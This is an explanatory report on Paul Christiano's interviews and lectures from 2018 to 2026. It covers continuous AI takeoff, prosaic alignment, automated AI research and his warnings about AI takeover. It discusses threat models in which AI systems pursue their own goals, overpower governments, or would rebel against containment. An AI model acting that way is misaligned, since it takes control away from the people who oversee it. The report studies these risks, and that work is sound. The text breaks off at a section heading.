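# Paul Christiano's podcast interviews on gradual AI takeoff and aligning ordinary machine learning

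## Who is Paul Christiano, and which interviews are in question?

Paul Christiano is an American computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. He helped invent the training method that turned language models into usable chatbots, and he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. Other researchers know him best for two positions he set out in blog posts. He expects AI to transform the world through a continuous rise in capability rather than a sudden leap, and he thinks researchers should learn to align the kind of AI that current machine-learning methods produce. From 2018 to 2026 he explained these positions, and changed parts of them, in long recorded conversations. In the latest one, from November 2026, he warned that AI able to overpower governments might exist within a year.

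### His career

Christiano studied mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and received a doctorate in theoretical computer science from Berkeley in 2017. He joined OpenAI that year and stayed until 2021. The OpenAI Foundation (2026), in *Paul Christiano joins OpenAI Foundation Board*, credits him with leading OpenAI's alignment research in those years. Daniel Filan (2021) interviewed him for AXRP, a podcast on research into existential risk from AI. Filan said more specifically that Christiano joined as a researcher and eventually ran the team that worked on aligning language models.

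He then founded ARC. One of its early teams tested whether companies' models were becoming dangerous, and later became the independent organisation METR. ARC now does mostly theory. In his August 2026 lecture *Explaining computational phenomena*, Christiano said the aim was to find mathematical explanations for what neural networks compute. The work rests on the conjecture that every surprising behaviour of a computation has such an explanation. He regards the work as a backup in case present alignment methods fail, and thinks the work is more likely to fail than succeed. In 2023 he was also a trustee of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. The trustees were due to eventually choose most of Anthropic's directors. Dwarkesh Patel raised this with him in *Preventing an AI takeover* (2023).

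In 2024 Christiano became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, an agency within the Commerce Department's standards body that has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He held that post until 2026 and still advises the agency. He published little in those years, and Rob Wiblin said he regretted this when he introduced Christiano's 2026 lectures on the 80,000 Hours Podcast. The list of interviews also has a gap between October 2023 and November 2026.

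On 9 September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he would sit on the boards of both. According to the Foundation's own notice, however, he is a director of the nonprofit and a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also sits on the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practice across OpenAI and has formal authority to halt model releases. In his continuing role as a government adviser, he recuses himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

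### The terms

Christiano defines alignment fairly narrowly. In his first interview for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he described it as the task of making AI that is "trying to do the thing" people want done. An AI that tries to help but makes mistakes is therefore aligned but incompetent, while one that pursues something else is misaligned, however capable it is. Speaking to Filan, he used the fuller name "intent alignment". He worried that it is easy to train AI for profits, website visits and presses of an approval button, but hard to train it for good government or for helping us find out what we want. He used "safety" more broadly, for everything that might go badly with AI, including the politics.

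Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people compare pairs of a model's outputs and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the first model then trains to score well on those predictions. Designers don't have to define a good answer, but the method relies on people recognising one, and people cannot reliably judge work they do not understand. In October 2026 he told reporters that RLHF would probably break down at some point, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026).

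Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. In a continuous takeoff, people are already using slightly weaker AI when each new stage arrives. This can still happen quickly, and much confusion about Christiano's views comes from taking "gradual" to mean "slow" or "distant". A timeline, by contrast, is a forecast of when AI with a stated capability will exist. An intelligence explosion is the rapid acceleration that results when AI automates the research that improves AI. It is expected to produce superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at almost everything.

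In his first Toronto lecture, Christiano defined takeover, which is distinct from takeoff, as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone, including the US president, would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

Christiano is most often contrasted with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Its leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, who has worked in the field in the San Francisco area since 2016, recalled that for much of that time the field had two main intellectual leaders, Yudkowsky and Christiano, and that Christiano was the hopeful one. Others in the discussion doubted that he had ever had that role with the wider public.

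### The two written positions

Christiano published *Prosaic AI alignment* on his blog in 2016. By "prosaic" AI he meant a system as capable as a person that developers build by scaling up existing methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about the nature of intelligence. He argued that this might well happen, and that if it did, nobody would know how to align the result, and building it would not necessarily teach them. If he is right, researchers cannot postpone the problem on the grounds that nobody knows what powerful AI will look like, because current systems may be early versions of it. They can also run experiments on those systems, which is harder to do with a machine nobody has thought of yet. The research programme that follows from this argument is called prosaic alignment. The post does not claim that the problem is easy, though people sometimes read it that way. Christiano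 was "extremely unhappy" with what he called a significant risk of trouble.

*Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that before anyone builds an enormously capable AI, somebody will have built a slightly worse one. People will use the slightly worse one in business, research and war as soon as it is worth using, so it will already have changed the world a great deal by the time the better one arrives. A single project therefore probably won't leap from an ordinary world to overwhelming power. Christiano tied the claim to a test in terms of economic growth, so it could in principle be shown to be wrong. He did not claim that AI would come late, and if anything his argument implies that its large effects will come sooner, because weaker systems will have theirs first.

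### The conversations

The interviewers differ in what they know and whom they address. Wiblin spoke to a general audience interested in doing good. After a first session with Christiano in 2018, he and his producer liked the result enough to record another 90 minutes. The published episode discusses both blog posts and the differences with MIRI. The second 80,000 Hours conversation, which Wiblin and Harris (2019) published as *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, is partly about other topics, including messages to a civilisation that might follow ours, selling shares in harmful companies, and whether stuffy rooms make people stupider. Filan asks questions as a fellow specialist. Bankless is a podcast about cryptocurrency and finance, and most of this was new to its listeners. Patel interviews scientists and heads of AI companies at length and presses them.

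The Hinton Lectures are an annual series in Toronto that the AI Safety Foundation runs and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton helped found. They are not interviews, but this report includes them because Christiano made his fullest recent case in them and 80,000 Hours released them as a podcast episode later that month.

| Date | Conversation | Interviewer and length | Main matter |
|---|---|---|---|
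| 2018 | 80,000 Hours Podcast, episode 44 | Rob Wiblin; almost four hours | What alignment is, competition between developers, how AI will arrive, training AI with the help of AI |
| August 2019 | 80,000 Hours Podcast, episode 62 | Rob Wiblin | A year's progress in alignment research, changes in his views, several unrelated subjects |
| December 2021 | AXRP, episode 12 | Filan | How misaligned AI could end human control, timelines, alignment techniques |
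| 2023 | Bankless | Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman | The danger from AI, for newcomers |
| October 2023 | Dwarkesh Podcast | Patel; 3 hours 7 minutes | Timelines, takeover, responsible scaling policies, ARC's research |
| 9–11 November 2026 | Hinton Lectures, Toronto | Three lectures; about two hours as 80,000 Hours edited them | Why AI might try to take over, why it could succeed, what to do |
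| 16 November 2026 | Dwarkesh Podcast | Patel; 99 minutes | Superintelligence within a year, theft of models, the case for pausing |

Patel's two interviews are the easiest to compare because he published a list of chapters with times for each. In 2023, he and Christiano spent about 27 minutes on responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits to having stated safeguards in place before its models pass stated danger thresholds, or else to stop scaling. They spent another 37 minutes on ARC's research. No chapter title in the later interview, *We could be 12 months away from AIs* (2026), mentions either subject. About 24 minutes of that interview cover the danger that China steals the most powerful models and whether developers should pause at once.

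### How far to trust the record

The transcripts of these interviews vary in quality, and the 2023 one is the weakest. A notice on Patel's page says that software generated it, that it may contain errors, and that a human version would replace it in about a week. The notice was still there in May 2026. The transcript has Christiano talking of building "a new species of mines", where he plainly said "minds". The 80,000 Hours transcripts also contain slips, such as the world heading off "in a bad reaction" in 2018, presumably a bad direction. Errors like these do little harm because the sentence stops making sense, so readers can notice and correct them. A missing "not" or a misheard figure would be harder to notice because the sentence would still make sense, so a surprising remark that appears only once, in the 2023 transcript alone, deserves some caution until the recording confirms it.

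Hosts and reporters add their own inaccuracies. Patel's spoken introduction in 2026 calls Christiano the former head of the US AI Safety Institute, but he was its head of safety. The episode notes say that he "invented" RLHF, which he did with colleagues. The headline about being 12 months from AI that can overthrow the government omits the condition Christiano put on his estimate, that developers do not slow down. Accounts of the lectures also differ slightly. In the 80,000 Hours transcript of the first evening, he sees meaningful risk within six to 12 months. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as saying six to 18 months on the second evening, though he may well have said both.

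That would be typical of him, because he gives numbers loosely and tells his listeners so. In 2018 he guessed that without competition between developers the alignment problem would be "a third as large or something like that". In Toronto he said that nobody has a quantitative model or a set of comparable past events for estimating the chance of a takeover, and that any number is "someone's subjective opinion". A change of a few percentage points between interviews is therefore no evidence that he changed his mind. When he has changed his mind, he has tended to say so. In 2019 he told Wiblin that his picture of alignment had changed greatly in six years, mostly because he had earlier "reasoned incorrectly about lots of things".

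Christiano's positions of power matter more for his 2026 interviews than for the earlier ones. Patel's notes describe him as speaking as a private citizen, and 80,000 Hours says he speaks for himself and not for the OpenAI Foundation. But he can't set aside what he knows as a director, or say all of it. When he met reporters in October, he did not discuss the decisions of particular companies. In his *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (2026), he wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Commenters said he had softened his tone because he was a director. One of them, a former OpenAI employee, was "sad and disappointed" at the appointment and argued that ties to the company had led safety researchers, including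 Christiano and himself, to behave with too little integrity.

In the same discussion, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard leaving agreement in 2021, which barred former staff from disparaging the company, and that he had never addressed it in public. He gave the 2021 and 2023 interviews with Filan, Bankless and Patel after signing, so if he says little against OpenAI in them, that isn't good evidence that he had few criticisms.

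Christiano could also be suspected of exaggerating the danger. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) relays a remark in Gizmodo that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them do it, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. Christiano runs such an organisation. But his seat on the board gives him at least as strong a reason to play the danger down, and in 2026 he described the danger in starker terms than he had before he took the seat.

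## What did he mean by a gradual takeoff?

Christiano meant that AI would greatly speed up the world economy for some years before it transformed the world. He made this testable in *Takeoff speeds* by predicting that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubled. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

### The four-year test

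World output grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in eight years would require growth of 9% a year, doubling in four would require 19%, which the world economy has never reached, and doubling in one would require 100%. So the scenario that Christiano called slow includes four years of growth at about six times the normal rate, followed by even faster growth. He thought AI that was "merely very powerful" might bring growth of around 50% a year, and that getting from there to 100% would probably take years.

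"Complete" means that the four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts. Without that condition, the prediction could hardly fail, because any year in which output doubles is also part of a four-year period in which it doubles.

A post on LessWrong, *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, contains a sum that shows how little warning the test guarantees. Suppose AI can replace people in any job, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the figures run like this:

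| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Year 5 is the first year in which total output doubles. Output rises from 101 to 200 over the previous four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes that doubling, so Christiano's prediction comes true. Yet at the end of year 2 the economy is growing at only 7% a year, and by the end of year 5 it has doubled in twelve months. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the prediction would fail. The first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced about an eighth as much as people, and output would have risen by only about an eighth over the previous four years, on top of its usual growth.

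Yudkowsky rejected the prediction in September 2021, when he went through the essay passage by passage at the start of a written exchange with Christiano. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone died within seconds, with no four-year doubling first. He also objected to Christiano's remark that a slower takeoff means faster progress. AI's large effects come sooner in a slow takeoff, he argued, only if superintelligence arrives on the same date in both cases, and people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later. That seems a fair correction, because Christiano's argument puts the large effects earlier relative to superintelligence but doesn't settle how far off either of them is.

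World output is also an imperfect measure of danger. Christiano used it as a proxy for other effects, including large military advantages. But AI could give one group a military lead, or gain control of important computer systems, before it added much to output in areas such as construction and medicine.

### Gradual and slow are different things

When Wiblin raised the subject in 2018, Christiano first warned him that the word "slow" could mislead. He thought it plausible that two years or so would pass between AI having a very significant economic impact and AI doing literally everything, and he knew most people would call that fast. He said people working on AI safety roughly agreed that progress would have exploded by the time AI reached human level, but disagreed about what the world would look like just before then.

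A continuous takeoff can be slow or fast, and so can a sudden one. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, expected a slow, continuous takeoff. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thought the AI revolution would resemble the Industrial Revolution, in which people improved one technology after another over decades or centuries, from gears to the steam engine to the railway.

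A takeoff can be both continuous and fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down. The post discusses a model by Tom Davidson, who estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and that clearly superhuman AI would follow within a year. The model has no built-in jump, but the speed of the takeoff depends heavily on how much computation it takes to train a human-level system. According to *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year would be about 40% if that requirement were 100,000 times lower than Davidson's central assumption.

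Yudkowsky's picture, in which ordinary life continues until the last few seconds, is sudden and fast. Few people defend the remaining combination, sudden and slow. It would occur if a lab found one missing idea and had a human-level system the next morning, but running a single copy took a warehouse full of scarce chips, and regulators kept it out of hospitals and off the roads. Capability would jump, but its effects could take 30 years to spread. For this reason, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* separates a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact, which depends much more on people's decisions about where to use AI. Christiano's test measures impact, though much of his argument for it concerns capabilities.

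### Why a slightly worse version should come first

He argues that many well-funded groups want useful AI, so they measure how useful their systems are and try to improve them. In the 2018 interview he said that worse versions of a technology generally come before better ones. People built bad computers before fast ones, and weak, unreliable, expensive explosives before very large ones. Similarly, a robot that can do an interesting task well comes after one that does it less reliably or at greater cost.

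He thought this regularity was strongest when people are trying to improve the quantity being measured. The number of books in the world once rose abruptly, he said, because nobody was trying to increase it, and at some point books became an efficient way of doing something. People have always cared about how quickly information travels, so he didn't expect to find such jumps in its history. He thought the usefulness of AI was like the speed of information in this respect.

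Christiano also expected investors' incentives to make takeoff gradual. *Takeoff speeds* considers a project that can raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world. Six months earlier, Christiano argued, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile to raise half as much and train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because the owner would then collect six months of "absurd profits", so somebody would have done that first.

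The argument also has to show that a slightly worse AI would matter. In 2018, Christiano told Wiblin that AI begins to matter well below human level. He compared AI progress to a series of animals, from insects through small fish, lizards, rats, crows and primates to humans, with a brain roughly ten times bigger at each step. He said AI at the level of a crow would already be good enough at movement to run general-purpose robots in factories, warehouses and construction, which he guessed made up between 10% and 25% of the economy. He thought it might even be better than people at science.

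He admitted that this last claim sounds odd, and defended it with chess. Chess seems to demand all of a person's intelligence, yet a program can beat any human with much less computation than an insect's brain performs, because its designers organised the computation for chess. Human brains didn't evolve for science either, and although they are clearly better suited to it than to chess, nobody knows how much better. He thought it fairly safe to assume that technological progress would accelerate wildly with brains at least ten times smaller than a human's, and plausible that brains a hundred or a thousand times smaller would be enough. This comparison with animals is the most concrete thing the interview adds to the essay's case, but it is guesswork, as he acknowledged to Wiblin by calling his picture "Paul's wild speculations".

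If he is right, the first developer of human-level AI gains less from it than people tend to assume. In 2018, such a system could perhaps have broken into computers everywhere, but in Christiano's scenario much dumber AIs have already taken over the easy targets. Competitors are also using their AIs for everything, so the developer can't be selective about which tasks to give its own. That makes safety harder, since people need AI that is safe at any task the economy offers. On the other hand, they see things go wrong while the stakes are smaller. He compared it to pressing a new button every day, where a mistake makes for a bad day but doesn't end the world until about the 60th button.

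He held these views tentatively. He put the chance of some developer gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, at roughly one in four, and guessed that people who disagreed with him would say two in three. A calculation about speed gave him the most sympathy for their view. If AI systems gained the equivalent of a doubled brain every three months, they would climb a rung of his ladder about every ten months, and two rungs separate the crow from the human. A developer who kept its work secret for nine months might then be far ahead of everyone, even without a sudden jump.

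### Objections

The most common objection comes from human evolution. Yudkowsky estimated that chimpanzees, our close relatives, have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but much less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. If a small biological change took primates from living in forests to building spacecraft, a small change to an AI might cause a similar jump in ability.

In the essay, Christiano answered that chimpanzees are nearly useless because evolution didn't select for usefulness. It selects for survival and reproduction in a particular environment, and traits it doesn't select for can change abruptly. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expected it to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that evolution didn't select humans for usefulness either. It selected them for making hand axes and outwitting one another, yet the same brains, which took only a modest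 number of new genes to evolve, could also build nuclear power stations. He argued that some small changes in the design of a mind therefore bring a huge range of abilities at once, and that AI developers could come across one too.

Yudkowsky has the stronger argument on one point. Christiano gave a good reason why the human case may not carry over to AI, but a reason to doubt one piece of evidence for a jump is not evidence that progress will be smooth. His evidence for smoothness was the record of other technologies. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* supports him there, since its review found that large technological jumps appear to be rare. But it sets aside cases where something goes from not existing to existing, because every new thing must do that once. Several of Yudkowsky's examples are close to such cases. The Wright brothers had earlier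 prototypes, as he pointed out, but those prototypes did not fly 80% as well as the one that worked.

In the interviews, Christiano gave two replies that are not in the essay. He told Wiblin that monkeys would probably never build a civilisation that went to space, however long people left them alone, but that this had less to do with stupidity than with how they imitate one another and how often they forget what others have learned. In 2023 Patel suggested that chimpanzees would have almost no economic value as they gradually grew smarter, until they were suddenly worth as much as a person. Christiano thought that "intensely domesticated" chimpanzees doing their best to be useful employees would already be worth quite a lot.

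He then conceded that the gap between a chimpanzee and a human is small compared with the gaps between generations of language models, and may well be smaller than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. A single new model could therefore go from chimpanzee to human level, even if ability rises smoothly with the computing power used in training. This is why he told Patel that he expected things to be "pretty abrupt". Users who see only finished models, a year or two apart, would notice a jump even though ability plotted against computing power would form a smooth curve.

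Others think present AI is missing a key insight, and that everything will change once somebody finds it. Christiano answered in the essay that this had rarely happened with other technologies, and that progress in AI had depended relatively little on single insights. He asked for good historical examples. Yudkowsky offered nuclear fission, the Go program AlphaGo, and AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than specialists expected. He said AlphaGo contained only a little new technology compared with earlier AI, but still broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

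Nuclear weapons are the strongest of these cases, and Christiano called them by far the best exception to his rule in 2018. But he thought there were much better reasons to expect a jump there than in AI, and that people tended to exaggerate the size of the nuclear jump. AlphaGo and AlphaFold are harder to dismiss because they are AI systems. However, each was a jump on one narrow task, and neither brought a jump in the economy, which is what his test measures.

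The most familiar argument for a sudden takeoff is that AI will improve itself. *Takeoff speeds* gives the same kind of answer as it does elsewhere, that AI which is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, and at 1.001 it grows without limit. The two reactors are almost identical, so having had a nearly critical one an hour earlier is no reassurance. He didn't deny that there would be a mediocre stage, but he thought it might last only a month or even an hour. Christiano can infer the order of events from his principle, but not how long the mediocre stage lasts. For that he needs his estimates of how fast AI improves, which are much less certain.

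The last objection is that companies, courts and regulators adopt technology slowly, so AI might become extremely capable while the economic statistics barely move. Yudkowsky gave the example of vaccines. Scientists can already design one in a day, and testing and approval take up the rest of the time, so he thought a better vaccine designer would change nothing. He expected the same of AI that could build houses, because building them is already illegal in many places. The first system able to bypass the bureaucracy would therefore arrive in a world that looked ordinary.

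Christiano wrote that current AI is slow to deploy, very powerful AI will be quick to deploy, and AI in between will take an intermediate length of time. In 2023 he gave Patel some numbers, which he described as made up, for a system trained with about 100,000 times the effective computation of GPT-4. Effective computation counts better algorithms as well as more chips. He gave even odds that the system would still be weaker than people in important ways. He also gave even odds that, if it was clever enough, it would need a great deal of "schlep", meaning tedious work such as collecting data about each job and reorganising offices around the system. That leaves about one chance in four that an employer could use it like a newly hired person.

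The schlep of fitting AI into workplaces supports Christiano's view that change takes time, but it weakens his claim that the weaker systems will have transformed the economy by the time the stronger ones arrive. If it takes five years to fit one generation of AI into workplaces, and the next generation arrives after two, the economy may never show the effect of the weaker one. He came close to admitting this to Patel. He said that economic trends would be easier to extrapolate once AI was doing actual jobs, but that by the time there were such "nice trends", the world would probably be a year or two from the end of the process. So he had already shortened the four-year warning, well before he warned in 2026 that a takeover might be possible within a year.

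### Handing over decisions

In a gradual takeoff, people give up control over time rather than on a single day. Companies, armies and police forces give AI one kind of work after another because it does the work better. Christiano told Wiblin that he saw the world heading toward machines making most decisions.

His best example of how this happens is a particle accelerator. An AI proposes a design and gives an argument from physics that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or they can refuse because they don't understand it and permanently give up a large range of things their AI could do for them. If they approve, they are judging the AI's results instead of its reasons. That may be good enough for an accelerator, which either works or doesn't. It is much less safe for a decision whose bad effects appear only after many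 years, or whose effects people can't recognise as bad.

A cautious owner could refuse one design they didn't understand and lose little, but Christiano thought competition would put an owner who always refused at a large disadvantage. He asked Wiblin to imagine a world where everybody's property was perfectly secure. A person who disliked the risks of AI could then stay on their land and move slowly while others hurried. In the actual world, faster technological progress brings a larger share of resources, many of which nobody has claimed yet. A country ten years ahead of its rival would expand into space first, and it would gain influence on Earth even if the two never went to war. So accelerator owners who insist on understanding every design can expect to lose ground to those who don't.

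Wiblin asked a listener's question about what would happen if some of the powerful AIs in such a world pursued people's aims and others didn't. Christiano's rough guess was that if 10% of them were aligned, people would get about 10% of the value they would get if all of them were. He reasoned that two parties who could fight usually do better to estimate who would win and divide things accordingly. He expected AI systems in the long run to be better than humans at reaching such bargains. In the short run, they might be very good at war and poor at diplomacy, in which case one party might crush everyone else.

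His estimate makes partial failure look tolerable, because ten per cent of the future is still an enormous amount. But a group with a tenth of the influence gets a tenth of the benefits only if the others expect to lose less by keeping the bargain than by fighting. The estimate also depends on takeoff being gradual enough that no single system gets far ahead.

### A good world after advanced AI

Patel began the 2023 interview by asking for a concrete picture of a good world after advanced AI. Christiano was reluctant to describe the distant future in detail, and said he usually thought about the best outcome that seemed achievable. In his typical picture, groups of people still compete economically and militarily, but AIs do the competing for them. People put their savings into an index fund, AIs run the companies in the fund, and people have little reason to work for money or fight in person.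 "The world still has a lot of war," he said, and he did not claim that anybody would love it. He was asking how life could be reasonably good in the long period before people found something better.

Christiano expected something like a strong world government only in the very long run. He thought wars waste so much that people will eventually learn to settle their conflicts without them. He regarded this as a problem of social technology that will take a long time to solve, though AI could speed up the work by doing a lot of the thinking.

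In the meantime somebody has to prevent people with powerful AI from killing one another. Christiano's default was to deal with particular dangers, especially those where attack is easier than defence, such as biological weapons. If people become so rich that an individual could afford a factory for a thousand tanks, the law should forbid building one. It could also forbid asking an AI how to murder a million people, which he thought a fairly easy rule to write. Persuasion worried him more, because there is no clear line between ordinary advice and a campaign to manipulate people with the help of a very good AI adviser. The rules would eventually have to be international. He thought this arrangement might last a very long time, but not for ever, because new dangers would keep appearing.

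Patel then asked whether people would want "gods who are enslaved forever". Christiano gave an answer in several parts that was neither a yes nor a no.

Christiano wanted to keep the development of AI from forcing a decision about what should come after present-day humanity. The technology might develop within years, but people would normally work out that decision over generations. He therefore thought AI companies should build systems that are fit to run a company or fight a war on people's behalf, without forcing anyone to decide now who should inherit the world. If the only way to cope with a technology is to be ready to hand the world over to it, he thought nobody should be building it. He doubted that he would be happy to see humans discarded in favour of machines even a hundred years from now. He was a trustee of Anthropic at the time, and said he would be unhappy if the company made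 such a decision, or if he had to make it himself.

Christiano also thought there was a significant chance that people would eventually build AI systems that it would be seriously wrong to mistreat, and he did not rule this out even for GPT-4. He would much prefer AI that, like a calculator, helps people find out what is true but cannot suffer. He thought developers who don't know which kind they are building should stop until they do. He most disliked the prospect of companies accepting that their AIs may be persons and still building vast numbers of them for profit.

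He was equally firm that developers should mostly not build an AI they know would rebel if it could. He saw containment measures as a backup, in case developers had wrongly believed that their systems were harmless. Patel compared such AIs to a militia in the United States, whose members keep their rights even though the state must stop them from overthrowing it. Christiano replied that somebody worried about an armed uprising should not create another trillion people who might join it.

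So he is really objecting to the creation of minds that would need permanent control. But he also told Patel that if companies kept training AI as they did in 2023, they would probably end up with systems that it was "totally inappropriate" to treat as tools. If he was right, the industry was heading away from the good world he had just described, which depends on AIs that are content to work for people. The competition that drives the gradual handover in his account also makes it hard for any one company to stop and find out what it has built.

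He did not rule out that humans might one day choose AI successors. If most people wanted that, he would consider it a legitimate but complicated position, though he wouldn't want to be the one who set it in motion. In 2023 he saw no sign that most people did. He did not want to hand the world to GPT-5 or GPT-6 because it seemed clever, when its character would have been shaped by accident, by text from the web and by what was good for making money. He liked people now better than the people of 500 years ago, and liked those people better than the ones who lived 5,000 years before them. He wanted AI to leave room for that improvement to continue.

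## Do his 2026 warnings abandon the gradual picture?

Christiano has partly abandoned the gradual picture. He still thinks that each AI system will follow from a slightly weaker one, so he does not share Yudkowsky's view that ordinary life could continue until the last few seconds. But in 2018 he also predicted some years of extraordinary economic growth before AI transformed everything, and his 2026 warnings are hard to reconcile with that. He now expects the weaker systems to do their most important work inside AI companies, where they will speed up the research that produces their successors.

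### How AI research could speed itself up

He described the mechanism in September 2026, in his *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*. At present AI mostly assists human researchers. Once AI does all of the research, a better training method makes each automated researcher more capable and lets the company run more of them, so they find the next improvement sooner. Christiano thought full automation could be several months or several years away, and noted that OpenAI had predicted it might have the necessary capabilities within 18 months.

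Two things hold the process back. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work. They also need chips to test their ideas, and adding researchers, human or artificial, does not supply more chips. Christiano called the evidence very uncertain, but thought the feedback might be strong enough to overcome both limits. In that case, he wrote, six months of full automation could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models. He believed the result would be superintelligence.

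He made a similar claim to Patel in November, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in his newsletter, thezvi, as the possibility of ten years of AI progress in one year. BetaKit quotes Christiano making a separate claim at the second Hinton Lecture, where he found it "reasonably likely that we will see another 10 years of progress" before any slowdown. There he was estimating how far AI can go before it runs into limits, which does not imply that it would get there in a year.

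His alarm doesn't depend entirely on the feedback, either. In the same lecture he said there was no evidence that progress would slow in the next four years. Based on progress since 2018, he thought that in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. If automated research doesn't speed itself up, he would push this forecast back by some years, but not withdraw it.

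### When the feedback sustains itself

Once AI does all the research, whether progress accelerates depends largely on how many times AI efficiency doubles each time a company's total research effort to date doubles. Efficiency here means the amount of useful AI work the company gets from the same chips. Progress accelerates if efficiency doubles more than once and fades if it doubles less than once.

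The dividing line is at one because a company whose AI has become twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers. The next doubling will be harder, but the larger workforce will finish it in less time than the previous one took if it requires less than twice as much work, and in more time if it requires more than twice as much. The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes six months and a lack of chips never slows the research.

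| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of total research | Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Months taken by each of the first five doublings | Time for all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 17 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2½ years |
| ½ | 4 times | 6, 12, 24, 48, 96 | 15½ years |

In the top row, the intervals shrink so quickly that they never total more than 20½ months, however many doublings there are. Efficiency can't become infinite, so the process must reach some physical limit, and nobody knows how far away that limit is.

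The table also helps show what it would take to fit ten years of progress into one. At one doubling every six months, ten years of progress is 20 doublings. If AI assistance had already cut the first doubling to three months, all 20 would take a little over ten months with a ratio of 2, or about two years with a ratio of 1.2. Either way, the ratio would have to hold while efficiency improved a millionfold, which is a strong assumption because people estimate the ratio from past data.

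The researcher Carl Shulman worked through a version of this calculation on Patel's show in 2023, a few months before Christiano first appeared there. He started with the history of computer chips. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb had found that keeping chips improving at their usual rate took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s, or roughly four doublings. Over the same period chips improved about a millionfold, or 20 doublings, so performance doubled about five times for each doubling of research.

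Five is far above one, but it probably overstates the feedback. Chipmakers spent vastly more on factories over those decades, so research doesn't account for all of the gains. An AI that designs a better chip must also wait for somebody to manufacture it. Christiano's six-month scenario avoids this wait by counting only improvements in algorithms, which a company can use as soon as the code runs. But nobody has kept comparable records of how much research went into better algorithms.

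Chips matter for algorithms too, because researchers have to run experiments. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers, with the same chips, multiplies research output by only 1.4. In the top row of the table, each doubling then takes 1.4 times as much work as the one before, done 1.4 times as fast, so every doubling takes six months. Progress in the middle row, which was steady, now slows down. For progress to accelerate, the ratio now has to be above 2 instead of above 1. Better algorithms reduce the problem, since many experiments then need less computing power, but they don't help much when an idea can only be tested in a training run of the largest size.

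Attempts to measure these quantities have not settled the matter. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can replace chips. Their basic model implied that it can. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, they found instead that labour and chips need each other, which would stall the feedback. In 2024, researchers at the forecasting group Epoch AI had estimated the ratio itself for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records of the effort behind it. They got about 0.8, which is below the line. But chess programming is a small, old field, and improving a chess program does not automate the work of writing one.

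Two of those researchers, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, have since co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. Besiroglu told Patel, in *AGI is still 30 years away*, that speaking of an intelligence explosion was like calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion". Raw power grew dramatically, but farming, transport, law, finance and cities also changed, and in his view none of these alone explains the Industrial Revolution. He expects AI to need similar changes alongside it. The comparison works well for the whole economy but less well for an AI company, which needs code, ideas and experiments to improve its models and doesn't have to wait for changes in agriculture.

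### Two years of progress in one at Anthropic

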